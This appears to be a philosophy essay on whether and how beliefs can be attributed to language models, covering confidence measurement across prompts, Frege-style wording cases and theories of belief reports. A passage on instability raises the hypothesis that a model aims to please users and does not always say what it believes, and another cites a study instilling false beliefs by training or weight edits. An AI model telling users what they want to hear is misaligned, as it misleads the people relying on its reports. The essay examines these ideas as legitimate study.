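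*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that when scientists say a model is 80% confident, they mean it literally. The paper considers it plausible that models have such degrees of confidence, but finds the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, the reported figures may be generally false, because the techniques that produce them may not track the truth.

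### One number behind sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder address this kind of doubt by using 16 prompts instead of relying on a single question. They assume that the model has a hidden degree of belief z about each case, such as whether a particular patient has kidney disease, and that all its answers about the case depend on z. In three prompts, they ask how likely the disease is, and in the other 13 they ask for a decision. One decision prompt contains only the question of whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, they also specify how sure the model should be, using a minimum probability, the relative harm of missing a case, or a bet.

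If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, a model that wants points should accept it when

z × r ≥ 1 − z, which means z ≥ 1/(r + 1)

With r = 4, a coherent model should accept if z is at least 20%. The other two forms use matching thresholds, so it should make the same decision in all three.

For each decision prompt j, they fit this equation:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

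Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The ratio of the two fitted numbers determines how high z must be before the model answers yes half the time, and β_j determines how sharply its answers change around that point. β_j is restricted to positive values, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such a restriction, a good fit would show nothing, because a single number with enough digits could encode any set of answers.

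To test the idea on new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They tried nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions remained good when the form of decision or the subject was new to the method. A single probability answer from one of these models gave over 90% of the predictive success of all its other answers combined.

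Weaker models fitted much less well, and the form of the question affected them more. They often said yes only at a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest model. Inconsistency can therefore decline as models become more capable, which suggests that it was not a sign of fine-grained beliefs.

The study is strong evidence that capable models have stable degrees of belief, but it doesn't show how finely to divide what they believe. The prompts about a patient always say "chronic kidney disease", and the prompts about a game of Werewolf always use the suspect's name, such as "Jamie". Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which hardly improved the predictions. This isn't evidence against separate beliefs for separate wordings, because with only one wording there was no difference for a second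 number to explain.

### Adding a second wording

Their method would be easy to extend. In one game, Jamie speaks last, so half of the prompts could ask about "Jamie" and half about "the player who speaks last". The experimenter would then compare a version with one hidden number for each case against a version with a separate number for each wording. Later, the experimenter would remind the model that Jamie is the player who speaks last. The three readings imply different results.

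| Reading | One number for both wordings | A number for each wording | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, measured with some noise | Predicts well | Hardly any better | Little changes |
| Two fine-grained beliefs | Predicts badly | Predicts well | The two numbers come together |
| No belief | Predicts badly | Predicts badly | Answers still vary |

In this example the transcript includes the speaking order, so a model with two beliefs would have failed to use information in its input. The experimenter would have to remove that information to create a real Frege case. The results could also be mixed, with the model having one number for Jamie, two for another player, and no stable number for a third.

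Existing results on names, languages and paraphrases already point to such a mixture. Capable models handle ordinary paraphrases well, which is hard to explain if they have no beliefs. But much of their trouble with names and scripts seems to come from failing to use information they have. In the table's terms, that failure would indicate neither two settled beliefs nor a lack of belief.

### What philosophers conclude from unstable answers

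Murray Shanahan is among the most cautious about attributing beliefs to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his view that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. Shanahan's second reason is harder to answer. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, he argues that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

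Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem another was writing yesterday. This would explain why a model answers differently in two conversations, but it doesn't help if both questions about the cup come up in the same conversation. The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. We can test this, because the answers should then change with what the user seems to want to hear, but a question about a cup and a dog gives no hint of what the user wants to hear.

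Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute beliefs to models much more readily. On Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, they argue that models have beliefs and desires because models can answer questions and make suggestions. Someone who holds this view could treat a model's changed answer as a mistake or a change of mind, as we would a person's.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that only readily observable facts about a believer matter to whether it believes something. He compares belief to a personality trait. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever the brain is like inside. Because he counts conscious experience among the relevant facts, he introduces "belief\*" for systems that behave the right way but may not be conscious. A model believes\* that P if, when asked, it consistently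 says P or something of similar content, and if it also uses P where relevant, rarely denies it, and keeps to it unless it gets new evidence.

By this standard, an unstable answer counts against belief\*, but only on the topic in question. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, and a few lines later it said cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that the model probably had no belief\* about this, though models of the time were very stable on the capital of France. The standard still applies, although the example is out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

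His phrase "similar content" leaves room for judgment, and he welcomes this. An attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose a nursing robot goes to the right drawer when someone asks for "the pills" but not when someone asks for "the medication". A nurse who always says "the pills" can truly say that it believes\* the pills are in that drawer. A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot should be more careful about attributing that belief.

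Chalmers also decides topic by topic whether a model has a belief. A model that always gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief, while one whose answer depends on the prompt seems to lack a stable belief. He compares the second case to people whom Schwitzgebel describes as "in-between" believers, and adds that such people may have beliefs relative to a context. His position is therefore a compromise between fine-grained beliefs and none.

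Friedman and Duede warn of other explanations to rule out. The model might merely accept a claim, as a lawyer accepts for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. What someone accepts can change with what is at stake, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence. Or the model's beliefs might be fragmented, like Stalnaker's compartments, with different ones guiding it in different settings. Researchers would find it hard to distinguish either case from ordinary belief with a probe. Friedman and Duede therefore want them to start with behaviour, varying the model's instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation.

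Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because models did so little, but this reason is weaker now. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents divide a task into steps, test their own work and change their plans when something fails, which gives an observer much more evidence than answers to questions do. If an agent names different folders for the same file depending on how the file is described, we can watch where the agent looks for it.

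### Two interpretations that predict the same behaviour

An interpretationist says that a model has whatever beliefs best explain what it does. On this view, we could decide whether those beliefs have coarse or fine contents by trying both and keeping whichever explains the model's behavior better, but sometimes both explain it equally well.

Take the office assistant that sends a draft to Okafor without knowing that Okafor is the new auditor. One interpreter uses coarse contents together with ways of believing them. The assistant believes, in the "Okafor" way, that this person will get the draft, but doesn't believe it in the "new auditor" way. A second interpreter uses fine contents and no ways of believing, so the assistant believes one proposition and not the other. We can translate between them mechanically:

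(coarse content P, believed in way g) ↔ (fine content P_g)

The second interpreter can predict from P_g everything the first predicts from the pair, so no experiment on the assistant's behaviour could favour one over the other.

Interpretationism rules out two ways of attributing beliefs because they fail to predict behaviour. With coarse contents alone, we would wrongly predict that the assistant will stop. With very fine contents, including a new one for every change of punctuation, we couldn't predict the answer to a sentence we hadn't tried. The two successful interpretations predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them depends on what we mean by the "best" explanation. Simplicity is little help, because one interpretation has fewer contents and the other does without ways of believing.

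An interpretationist can reply that no further fact settles the question. Chalmers observes that theories that base the content of a system's states on how the system uses them often leave that content partly indeterminate. His thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, but we could just as well say it represents that the room is at about 15.6 degrees Celsius, because it never treats the two differently. A language model may treat two descriptions differently, so we need some way to record the difference. But whether we record it as part of the content or separately may be our choice, like the choice of temperature scale.

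The choice still affects what we say. If we ask whether the assistant believed that the new auditor would get the draft, the first interpreter can say yes, meaning that it believed this in some way, while the second will say no. Someone who hears only their answers can't tell whether the two interpreters disagree about the assistant.

Looking inside a model can favour one description over another, but this may not break the tie. Friedman and Duede mention that probes of a model trained on Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the board by colour or by whose turn it was. But if researchers found two separate patterns in the assistant, one for "Okafor" and one for "the new auditor", Fodor would say that these are two vehicles with one content, and Frege could say that each has its own content. The representationalist would then face the same choice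 as the interpretationist.

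## Can beliefs be attributed to a model relative to a sentence without contradiction?

Two people can seem to contradict each other about whether the office assistant believed that the new auditor would get the draft, even if they expect the same behaviour from it. They could avoid this by tying each report to particular words. They could say, for example, that the assistant believed it as put by "Okafor will get the draft" but not as put by "The new auditor will get the draft". Such reports are easy to make consistent, but it is much harder to say how they bear on what the assistant believes, since we usually attribute beliefs without mentioning any wording.

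### Tying a report to a sentence

These reports have a general form:

Model M believes p as put by sentence S of language L, in context c, under elicitation method e.

We can report that, in a given context and under a given experimental method, a model M believes a proposition p relative to S, one of the sentences that express p. The report is true if M accepts S when an experimenter presents it in that context and uses that method. It doesn't cover other sentences.

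The attribution specifies a language because the same string can mean different things in different languages. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German. It specifies a context to settle what words like "he" and "today" refer to, and to cover cases like Paderewski's, where a believer accepts a sentence in one conversation and rejects it in another. It specifies a method of elicitation because a model may agree with a sentence in a questionnaire and then refuse to bet on it.

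Suppose an experimenter asks a model about three sentences, many times each. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Model accepts it | Model accepts its negation |
|---|---|---|
| S₁: "Everest was first climbed in 1953" | 95% | 5% |
| S₂: "L'Everest a été gravi pour la première fois en 1953" | 55% | 45% |
| S₃: "Chomolungma was first climbed in 1953" | 30% | 70% |

Chomolungma is the Tibetan name for Everest, so on the coarser views of content all three sentences express the same proposition, p. We will say that the model accepts a sentence if it agrees with it at least 60% of the time.

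"M believes p" contradicts "M does not believe p", but "M believes p as put by S₁" is compatible with "M does not believe p as put by S₃", because both are true of the model in the table. Two reports with the same sentence, language, context and method can still conflict.

The format is useful to people who think that S₁ and S₃ have the same content, as Stalnaker, Salmon, Williamson and Fodor do. Someone who thinks that contents are fine-grained does not need it here, because on that view the two sentences express different propositions, and a model can believe one without the other.

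Belief reports relative to sentences can easily be consistent, but their consistency doesn't settle whether the model has a belief independent of the sentence. A shop can be open on Monday and closed on Sunday, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is open regardless of the day. A suitcase can also weigh 22 kilograms on one scale and 24 on another, but it has a weight independent of the scales, so at least one of them is wrong. Reports relative to sentences might resemble the shop's opening hours or the scale readings.

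### Why Lewis's format is different

The format that David Lewis proposed for describing Karl also mentions a sentence, but only to name the proposition that it expresses, much as "the woman by the window" might pick out Anna. If Anna is also the tallest person in the room, then whoever has met the woman by the window has met the tallest person in the room. Similarly, writing [S] for the proposition that S expresses:

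If [S₁] = [S₃], then M believes [S₁] if and only if M believes [S₃].

Nothing like this holds for the sentence-relative form, in which M can believe p as put by S₁ and not as put by S₃.

According to Chalmers, Lewis wanted to know what Karl believes both as Karl could express it and as we could. These are still two names for one proposition. Suppose a log of a model's attitudes used this format with coarse propositions, and S₁ and S₃ expressed the same one. An engineer who recorded that the model believes the proposition expressed by S₁ and doesn't believe the one expressed by S₃ would have written a contradiction. A log of sentence-relative reports could hold both results, but a thousand propositions, each with 20 wordings and four methods, would need 80,000 entries.

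### Three ways back to a plain belief

People who ask whether a model believes that a drug is safe want an answer that doesn't depend on how the claim is worded. To get that answer from sentence-relative reports, we need a rule for combining the reports.

The most generous rule requires only some sentence:

M believes p if and only if M accepts at least one sentence that expresses p.

The model accepts S₁, so it believes p. It also accepts the negation of S₃, so it believes not-p. We can say both without contradiction, because we are attributing two conflicting beliefs to the model, not saying that it both has and lacks one. Russellians say much the same about Lois. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their reasoning with a girl called Sally, who may have walked to school even if she has never walked there naked. Likewise, Lois may believe something in one way even if she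 doesn't believe it in another.

If agreement with one wording of a claim is enough for belief, beliefs become too easy to find. Suppose a model has no view about a claim but has a 5% chance of agreeing with each wording by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance that it agrees with at least one of 50 wordings is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Researchers could attribute more beliefs to a model just by trying more wordings.

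Stephen Schiffer found another problem, this one for the person reporting the belief. An engineer who knows that Everest is Chomolungma may well think that the model believes Everest was first climbed in 1953 and doesn't believe Chomolungma was. If the two names contribute the same thing to a report, the engineer believes both a claim and its negation. We excuse Lois for this because she doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, but that excuse doesn't apply to the engineer, who knows that both names refer to the same mountain.

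A stricter rule requires every sentence:

M believes p if and only if M accepts all the sentences that express p.

If believing p requires accepting every sentence that expresses p, the model believes neither p nor not-p, since it accepts neither S₂ nor its negation. This rule never attributes both beliefs, but it attributes very few beliefs at all. If a model accepts each of 50 wordings with a probability of 98%, independently, it accepts all 50 only about 36% of the time. People would have even fewer beliefs, because someone who knows no French doesn't accept S₂. We could limit the rule to languages that the believer understands, but Lois would still have no belief about whether Superman can fly. A strict demand for semantic coherence has the same implication.

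A compromise is to count only the sentences that matter in the context of the report:

"M believes p" is true in a context if and only if M accepts every sentence for p that matters in that context.

Three speakers can truly say different things about what the same model believes at the same moment. A trekking company whose customers all write "Everest" in English needs only S₁, and can truly say that the model believes p. A publisher with readers in London and Paris needs both S₁ and S₂, and can truly say that the model doesn't believe p. The editor of a guidebook that uses only the name "Chomolungma" can truly say that the model believes not-p.

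None of them contradicts the others, which can seem like a defect. If the publisher told the trekking company "You're wrong, it doesn't believe that", most of us would hear a disagreement. Under this rule they don't disagree, because each speaker has a different set of sentences in mind. A weighted average of the three acceptance rates would avoid the sharp changes, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

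Ordinary reports also depend on the reporter to some extent. *Two Concepts of Belief* distinguishes "material" reports, which describe what someone in fact believes in the reporter's own terms, from "intentional" reports, which the believer would accept if they knew the reporter's language. Suppose a student believes that all the philosophy teachers at a university are very good. One of the teachers can say, as a material report, "She believes that I am good", even if the student doesn't know that this person teaches there. The reporter can even attribute consequences that the believer hasn't noticed. This needs a limit, because a false claim, combined with the truths, logically implies everything. The paper limits the attributable consequences to those that the reporter wants to presuppose.

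So the rule about relevant sentences is the most promising, provided that a report comes with enough information to tell which sentences are relevant. For example, "The model believes that Everest was first climbed in 1953" is informative if we know that someone tested the model in English using the name "Everest".

### Four tests

Philosophers of language have proposed several other ways to make a belief report depend on words. We can compare them by what they let us say about the model and a climber called Anna.

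- Substitution: Can it be true that the model believes Everest was first climbed in 1953 and false that it believes Chomolungma was?
- Sharing: Can the model and Anna have the same belief if they would express it differently?
- Inference: Anna said that Everest was first climbed in 1953, and the model believes what Anna said. Does it follow that the model believes Everest was first climbed in 1953?
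- Behaviour: Can the belief help to explain something the model does when S isn't involved, such as putting an unlabelled photograph of the first ascent in a folder marked "1953"?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives many inferences of the kind in the third test. For example, if Sara believes everything that Galileo says, and Galileo said that the earth moves, then Sara believes that the earth moves. The usual explanation is that saying and believing both relate people to propositions, so one person can believe the same proposition that another says.

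The sentence-relative form passes the substitution test by design. It also does fairly well on sharing, because it still mentions p, so Anna and the model can both believe p as put by different sentences. But suppose Anna says "Chomolungma was first climbed in 1953". The model believes this proposition as put by S₁, yet it would probably tell Anna that she is wrong. Whether it believes what she said depends on which recovery rule we use.

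### Believing a sentence to be true

Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist, since they would have to be abstract objects independent of any language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such doubts motivated the view that a report about what Columbus believed relates him to a sentence. Carnap developed a version of this view, and Quine wrote of a relation called "believes-true":

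Lois believes-true "Superman is strong".

Substitution can fail here because changing the name changes the sentence. Quine gave a similar example that doesn't involve belief. "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", another name for the same painter.

Church objected that Lois could believe that Superman is strong even if she spoke only German and had no relation to the English sentence. Quine went further and allowed that a mouse could fear-true an English sentence. He admitted that this was unnatural but compared it to "describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise". The comparison doesn't really help, because we can use "clockwise" to describe how the water turned without relating the water to clocks, whereas Quine's theory puts the mouse in a relation to the English sentence itself.

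Carnap replied that a believer need only accept some sentence that is suitably related to the reporter's, but then we have to say what the relation is. If the relation is expressing the same proposition, his theory brings back the propositions it was meant to avoid. The sentence-relative form doesn't face this objection, because it includes propositions from the start. But it still has the problem of deciding when two sentences express the same proposition.

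Church also had a subtler objection, the translation argument. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, sets it out step by step. Applied to a model, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that "The model believes that snow is white" means the same as "The model believes 'Snow is white'".
2. The Italian for the first is "Il modello crede che la neve è bianca". The Italian for the second is "Il modello crede 'Snow is white'", because the quotation names an English sentence.
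3. Someone who speaks only Italian learns what the model believes from the first Italian sentence but not from the second.
4. So the two Italian sentences differ in meaning, and the English sentences that they translate differ too.

Felappi replies that step 4 doesn't follow. People can't help understanding a quoted sentence if they know the language, which is why we avoid printing rude words even in quotation marks. If two English speakers hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'" and only one of them knows Italian, that person learns more, though both heard the same sentence with the same meaning. So the Italian speaker in step 3 might be ignorant because they don't know English, rather than because the two reports refer to different things.

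This is a good reply to the translation argument, but it doesn't help with the German-speaking Lois or the mouse. The translation argument is less of a problem for the sentence-relative form, since nobody has to claim that this form means the same as an ordinary report. It mentions S explicitly, so a translator should leave S untranslated.

Leaving S untranslated can even prevent a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* describes how Church used translation against Mates. Suppose we say that a model believes a strike lasted less than a period of fourteen days but doesn't believe that it lasted less than a fortnight. German has no single word for a fortnight, so both phrases get the same translation and the German claim contradicts itself. Church argued that reasoning can't be sound in one language and unsound in another, so the English claim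 can't be true either. But we can say in German, without contradiction, that the model accepts the English sentence containing "fourteen days" and not the one containing "fortnight".

Church thought that anyone who seems to doubt whether a fortnight is fourteen days really has a doubt about the words. Tyler Burge objected that the original doubt remains. People who understand "attorney" know that it applies to exactly the attorneys, so if they doubt whether it applies to all lawyers, they also doubt whether all lawyers are attorneys. The encyclopedia answers that they can draw this conclusion only if they have the information that "attorney" means attorney. We can at least look for this information in a model by asking it what the word means.

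Felappi also discusses Schiffer's problem about Zoltan, who speaks only Hungarian. Someone tells him that Pierre believes the English sentence "Snow is white". Zoltan now knows which sentence Pierre believes, but not what Pierre believes. He would be in the same position if he had a log that recorded only the sentences a model accepts. For him to use the log, each entry would need both a Hungarian sentence to specify p, as in Lewis's format, and the English sentence that the experimenter used.

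### Saying the same thing

Donald Davidson's theory avoids the difficulty about German speakers. He analysed "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two sentences:

Galileo said that. The earth moves.

In a report of what Galileo said, the word "that" points to the utterance that follows. Galileo didn't have to use the reporter's words, but he must have said something that "samesays" the reporter's utterance, which roughly means that it says the same thing. Later philosophers extended this account to belief. "Lois believes that. Superman is strong" doesn't imply "Lois believes that. Clark Kent is strong", because "that" points to a different utterance each time.

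This also blocks valid inferences. If I say "Lois believes that. Superman is strong" twice, I produce two utterances, so the second report doesn't follow from the first. Ian Rumfitt solved this by letting "that" refer to a type of utterance instead of a particular one. But the theory still has trouble with the inference from "Anna said something surprising" and "The model believes what Anna said" to "The model believes something surprising". Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer respond that we take an extra premise for granted when we find such inferences valid.

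Belief raises a further difficulty because people believe many things they never say. Lepore and Loewer suggest that an inner belief state can samesay the reporter's utterance. But you presumably believed five minutes ago that there was no pink elephant in your room, and it is hard to think you had a separate state for that belief. Davidson also needs to explain samesaying without relying on a shared proposition. He hoped a theory of truth for a language would do this, but critics doubt that it can, especially for beliefs.

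### Guises that nobody mentions

Mark Crimmins and John Perry keep coarse propositions and explain why substitution fails by holding that a belief report tacitly refers to the believer's way of thinking. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is about a proposition and her Superman way of thinking of the man. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" keeps the proposition but changes which way of thinking the report refers to, so the first report can be true and the second false.

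This view does well on the tests, since Anna and the model can believe the same proposition and the guise helps explain what each of them does. The usual objection is that no word in the report stands for the guise. If a sentence could express something that corresponds to none of its words, it would be hard to deny that "2 + 2 = 4" sometimes expresses that the speaker is going to the shop. People can use the sentence to communicate this if they agree on it beforehand, but the sentence itself doesn't express it.

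The sentence-relative form avoids this objection by stating its extra details. It also replaces the guise with a sentence S, which is easier to identify in a language model than a way of thinking. But S is the experimenter's wording of the proposition, and the model may represent the proposition in some other way.

Mark Richard thinks the meaning of "believes" varies with the context. On his theory, a report is true if the reporter's sentence is an acceptable translation of one of the believer's thoughts, and the conversation restricts which translations are acceptable. For example, "Clark Kent" can't translate Lois's inner name for Superman when we are discussing what she would say at a press conference, but it could in a conversation where the name didn't matter. This is close to the rule about relevant sentences, although Richard's restrictions apply to thoughts and not to the sentences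 a believer accepts.

His theory has a problem when the reporter is confused about who the believer is. Lois thinks that Superman has met the criminal Lex Luthor and that Clark has only read about him. She points to a photograph of Luthor and says, "Superman believes that he is evil", to convey how Luthor looks to Superman. She also says, "Clark believes that he is evil", to convey something that Clark learned from newspapers. Since Superman is Clark, both restrictions apply to one believer, and no translation satisfies both. Everything she says about his beliefs in those words is then false, even that Superman believes Luthor is identical to Luthor.

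The same could happen to a tester who compares two chatbots without knowing that both run on the same model. Richard replied that such a report is true if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict. Michael Nelson objects that this rule still counts some true reports as false.

### Being in a state like ours

Stephen Stich's account, which he sets out in *A Content Theory of Belief*, compares the believer with the reporter. When I say that someone believes that lead floats on mercury, I perform a little skit, in which I say "lead floats on mercury" without asserting it. My report means roughly this:

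The believer is in a belief state similar to the one that would have led me to say those words, if I had just said them as people usually express their beliefs.

Stich takes this partly from Davidson and partly from Quine, who called indirect quotation "an essentially dramatic act".

Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, and in what they refer to. Context determines which similarities matter. If we ask whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba, the answer depends on whether we have been discussing climate or politics.

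In one of Stich's examples, the producers of a quiz show don't want little Alice to win the grand prize. They can't ask her what E equals in Einstein's equation, because she believes that E = mc². If the story were about solving a physics problem, we would say that she doesn't really believe it. Another example is Mrs T, who gradually loses her memory until she retains little about President McKinley except that someone assassinated him. By then we hardly want to say that she believes it. But suppose she sees her husband receiving what seem to be electric shocks, and learns that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and now it seems obvious that she believes he was assassinated.

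One objection to Stich's account is that similarity makes every report vague, whereas changing a single word can make some belief reports false. He replies that similarity can be very precise in the right context. A visitor in a gallery may call two portraits very similar even if only one sitter wears earrings, but an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery wouldn't call them very similar if the forger had left out the earrings.

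This has the advantage of letting us attribute a belief to a language model for some purposes and not for others. A small model that recites a formula but can't use it is like Alice. But the reporter's own state is the standard of comparison, so a physicist and a child who both say that a model believes E = mc² are comparing its state with very different states. Similarity also isn't transitive. The model's state may be similar enough to Anna's, and Anna's to mine, even though the model's isn't similar enough to mine. Then I couldn't truly report that the model believes S, even if it believes what Anna said and Anna said what I would express with S.

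### What a reporter can infer

Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, make the reporter's beliefs part of the analysis in another way. On their theory, "Mary believes p" is true relative to a judge, usually the speaker or the hearer, if the judge can infer p by accepting some of Mary's beliefs for the sake of argument. The judge may also use their own beliefs as premises.

Suppose that Mary writes two answers in a test, "2 + 2 = 1 + 4" and "1 + 4 = 7". A judge who knows that 1 + 4 = 5 can reason from her first answer:

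2 + 2 = 1 + 4 (Mary's belief)
1 + 4 = 5 (the judge's belief)
So 2 + 2 = 5.

Mary therefore believes that 2 + 2 = 5. She also believes that 2 + 2 = 7, which follows from her two answers alone. But it doesn't follow that she believes every mathematical truth or falsehood, as it would if propositions were sets of possible situations. The theory requires a series of steps from particular beliefs, and nothing Mary wrote leads to a claim about imaginary numbers.

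The theory also covers people who use a word unusually. Hal thinks "prime" applies to numbers that are one less than a cube, and he correctly works out that 26 = 3³ − 1. Tancredi and Sharvit think we can truly say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is PRIME", with "prime" used first in Hal's sense and then in ours.

This fits the case of an agent whose file contains only "Tully was an orator". A judge who knows that Tully is Cicero can infer that Cicero was an orator, and so can report that the agent believes Cicero was an orator. Tancredi and Sharvit explain opaque and transparent readings by differences in the report's structure combined with differences between the judge's beliefs and the believer's.

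The theory has to restrict the inferences carefully. Otherwise a judge who already accepts p could infer p whatever the model believed. Relying on a judge's inferences also makes p less useful for explaining behaviour. The model wouldn't act on the belief that Cicero was an orator, because the judge supplies the premise that connects that belief with the file. To predict what the model will do, we would need to know which of the model's own beliefs the judge started from.

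| Account | Substitution can fail | Model and Anna can share a belief | "It believes what Anna said" supports inferences | Explains behaviour without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's format, with coarse propositions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in Frege cases |
| Quine: believes-true | Yes | Only if they accept the same sentence | Only if Anna used the reporter's sentence | Not without a further theory |
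| Davidson: samesaying | Yes | Yes, if their states samesay | Only with extra premises | Yes, if inner states can samesay |
| Crimmins and Perry: unspoken guises | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the guise stays fixed | Yes, through the guise |
| Richard: translation by context | Yes | Yes, if one sentence can translate both thoughts | Yes, if the restrictions stay fixed | Yes, through the inner representation |
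| Stich: similarity to the reporter's state | Yes, if wording matters in the context | To some degree | Not always | Yes, through similar causes and effects |
| Inference by a judge | Yes | Yes, relative to a judge | Probably, if the judge stays the same | Only through the underlying beliefs |
| The sentence-relative form | Yes | Yes, as put by different sentences | Only with a recovery rule | Only if the same state is at work |

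The accounts that best explain behaviour all refer to something inside the believer as well as to the words of the report. A sentence-relative report refers only to the sentence S and the model's response to it, so it needs evidence linking that response to what the model does elsewhere.

### What happens when a model reads the sentence

Galileo never heard the English sentence we use to report his belief. A language model, however, usually receives S as input during the measurement, and the probe classifies the activations that S has just produced. This might supply the connection between the reporter's sentence and the believer's vehicle that Fodor's more specific reports require.

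In some ways this connection is better than we could hope for with people. The same model given the same S after the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. We could then define the vehicle for S as whatever part of the activations reliably appears when the model reads S in a given context. We could record this vehicle directly, which we can't do with François's mental names for Romain Gary.

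A model has activations when it reads "The moon is made of cheese", whether or not it believes the sentence. At best, these activations represent the sentence's content. The belief would have to lie in some further feature, such as one that leads the model to accept the sentence.

This feature may also not have existed until someone asked. Stich remarks that probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles. A model that reads this sentence will reject it, but presumably it works out the answer on the spot from other information, as you would with the pink elephant. The model's response to S can still be evidence of a standing belief, just as the kick when a doctor taps a patient's knee is evidence of how the nerves were before the tap. But the response can also depend on S itself. If the model in the first table often rejects S₃ because "Chomolungma"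 is a rare word, the 30% figure may reflect how the model handles the name more than what it believes about the mountain.

To find out, we could look for the measured state when S is absent. An experimenter might proceed like this:

1. Find the part of the activations that differs when the model accepts S₁ and when it rejects it.
2. Give the model the task of sorting the photograph, without S₁ or any other sentence about the date.
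3. Alter that part of the activations during the task, and see whether the photograph ends up in a different folder. As a control, make a change of the same size in a random direction.
4. Make the same alteration while the model reads S₃.

If the photograph moves and the control doesn't have the same effect, then reading S₁ gave access to a state the model also uses when nobody has mentioned S₁. A report relative to S₁ would then help explain the sorting. If only the answers to S₁ change, the experimenter has only recorded a reaction to that sentence. The last step tests whether the model uses the same state under the other name.

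How well a belief report relative to one sentence predicts a model's other behavior will probably vary from case to case. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false beliefs instilled by training on documents affected tasks that didn't mention them, but those instilled by editing particular weights rarely did. For a model with edited weights, a report relative to the sentence the edit targeted could be true and still be almost useless for predicting anything else.

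Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that sentences of a public language can themselves be vehicles of thought, and that having a belief partly consists in being disposed to use such sentences. Most philosophers assume instead that beliefs come first and that public words get their meaning from what speakers believe and intend. If Speaks is right, a model's acceptance of S may be part of its belief, and we needn't look for an inner sentence that matches S.

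This would make sentence-relative reports much more important. But Speaks also bases the contents of beliefs on perception and on actions other than speech, and he requires the sentences to have a meaning in the thinker's linguistic community. A model that only reads and writes text has no perceptions in the usual sense, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs to our linguistic community. An agent that sorts photographs or edits files at least does something besides produce sentences, so an observer can check whether its actions agree with what it accepts.
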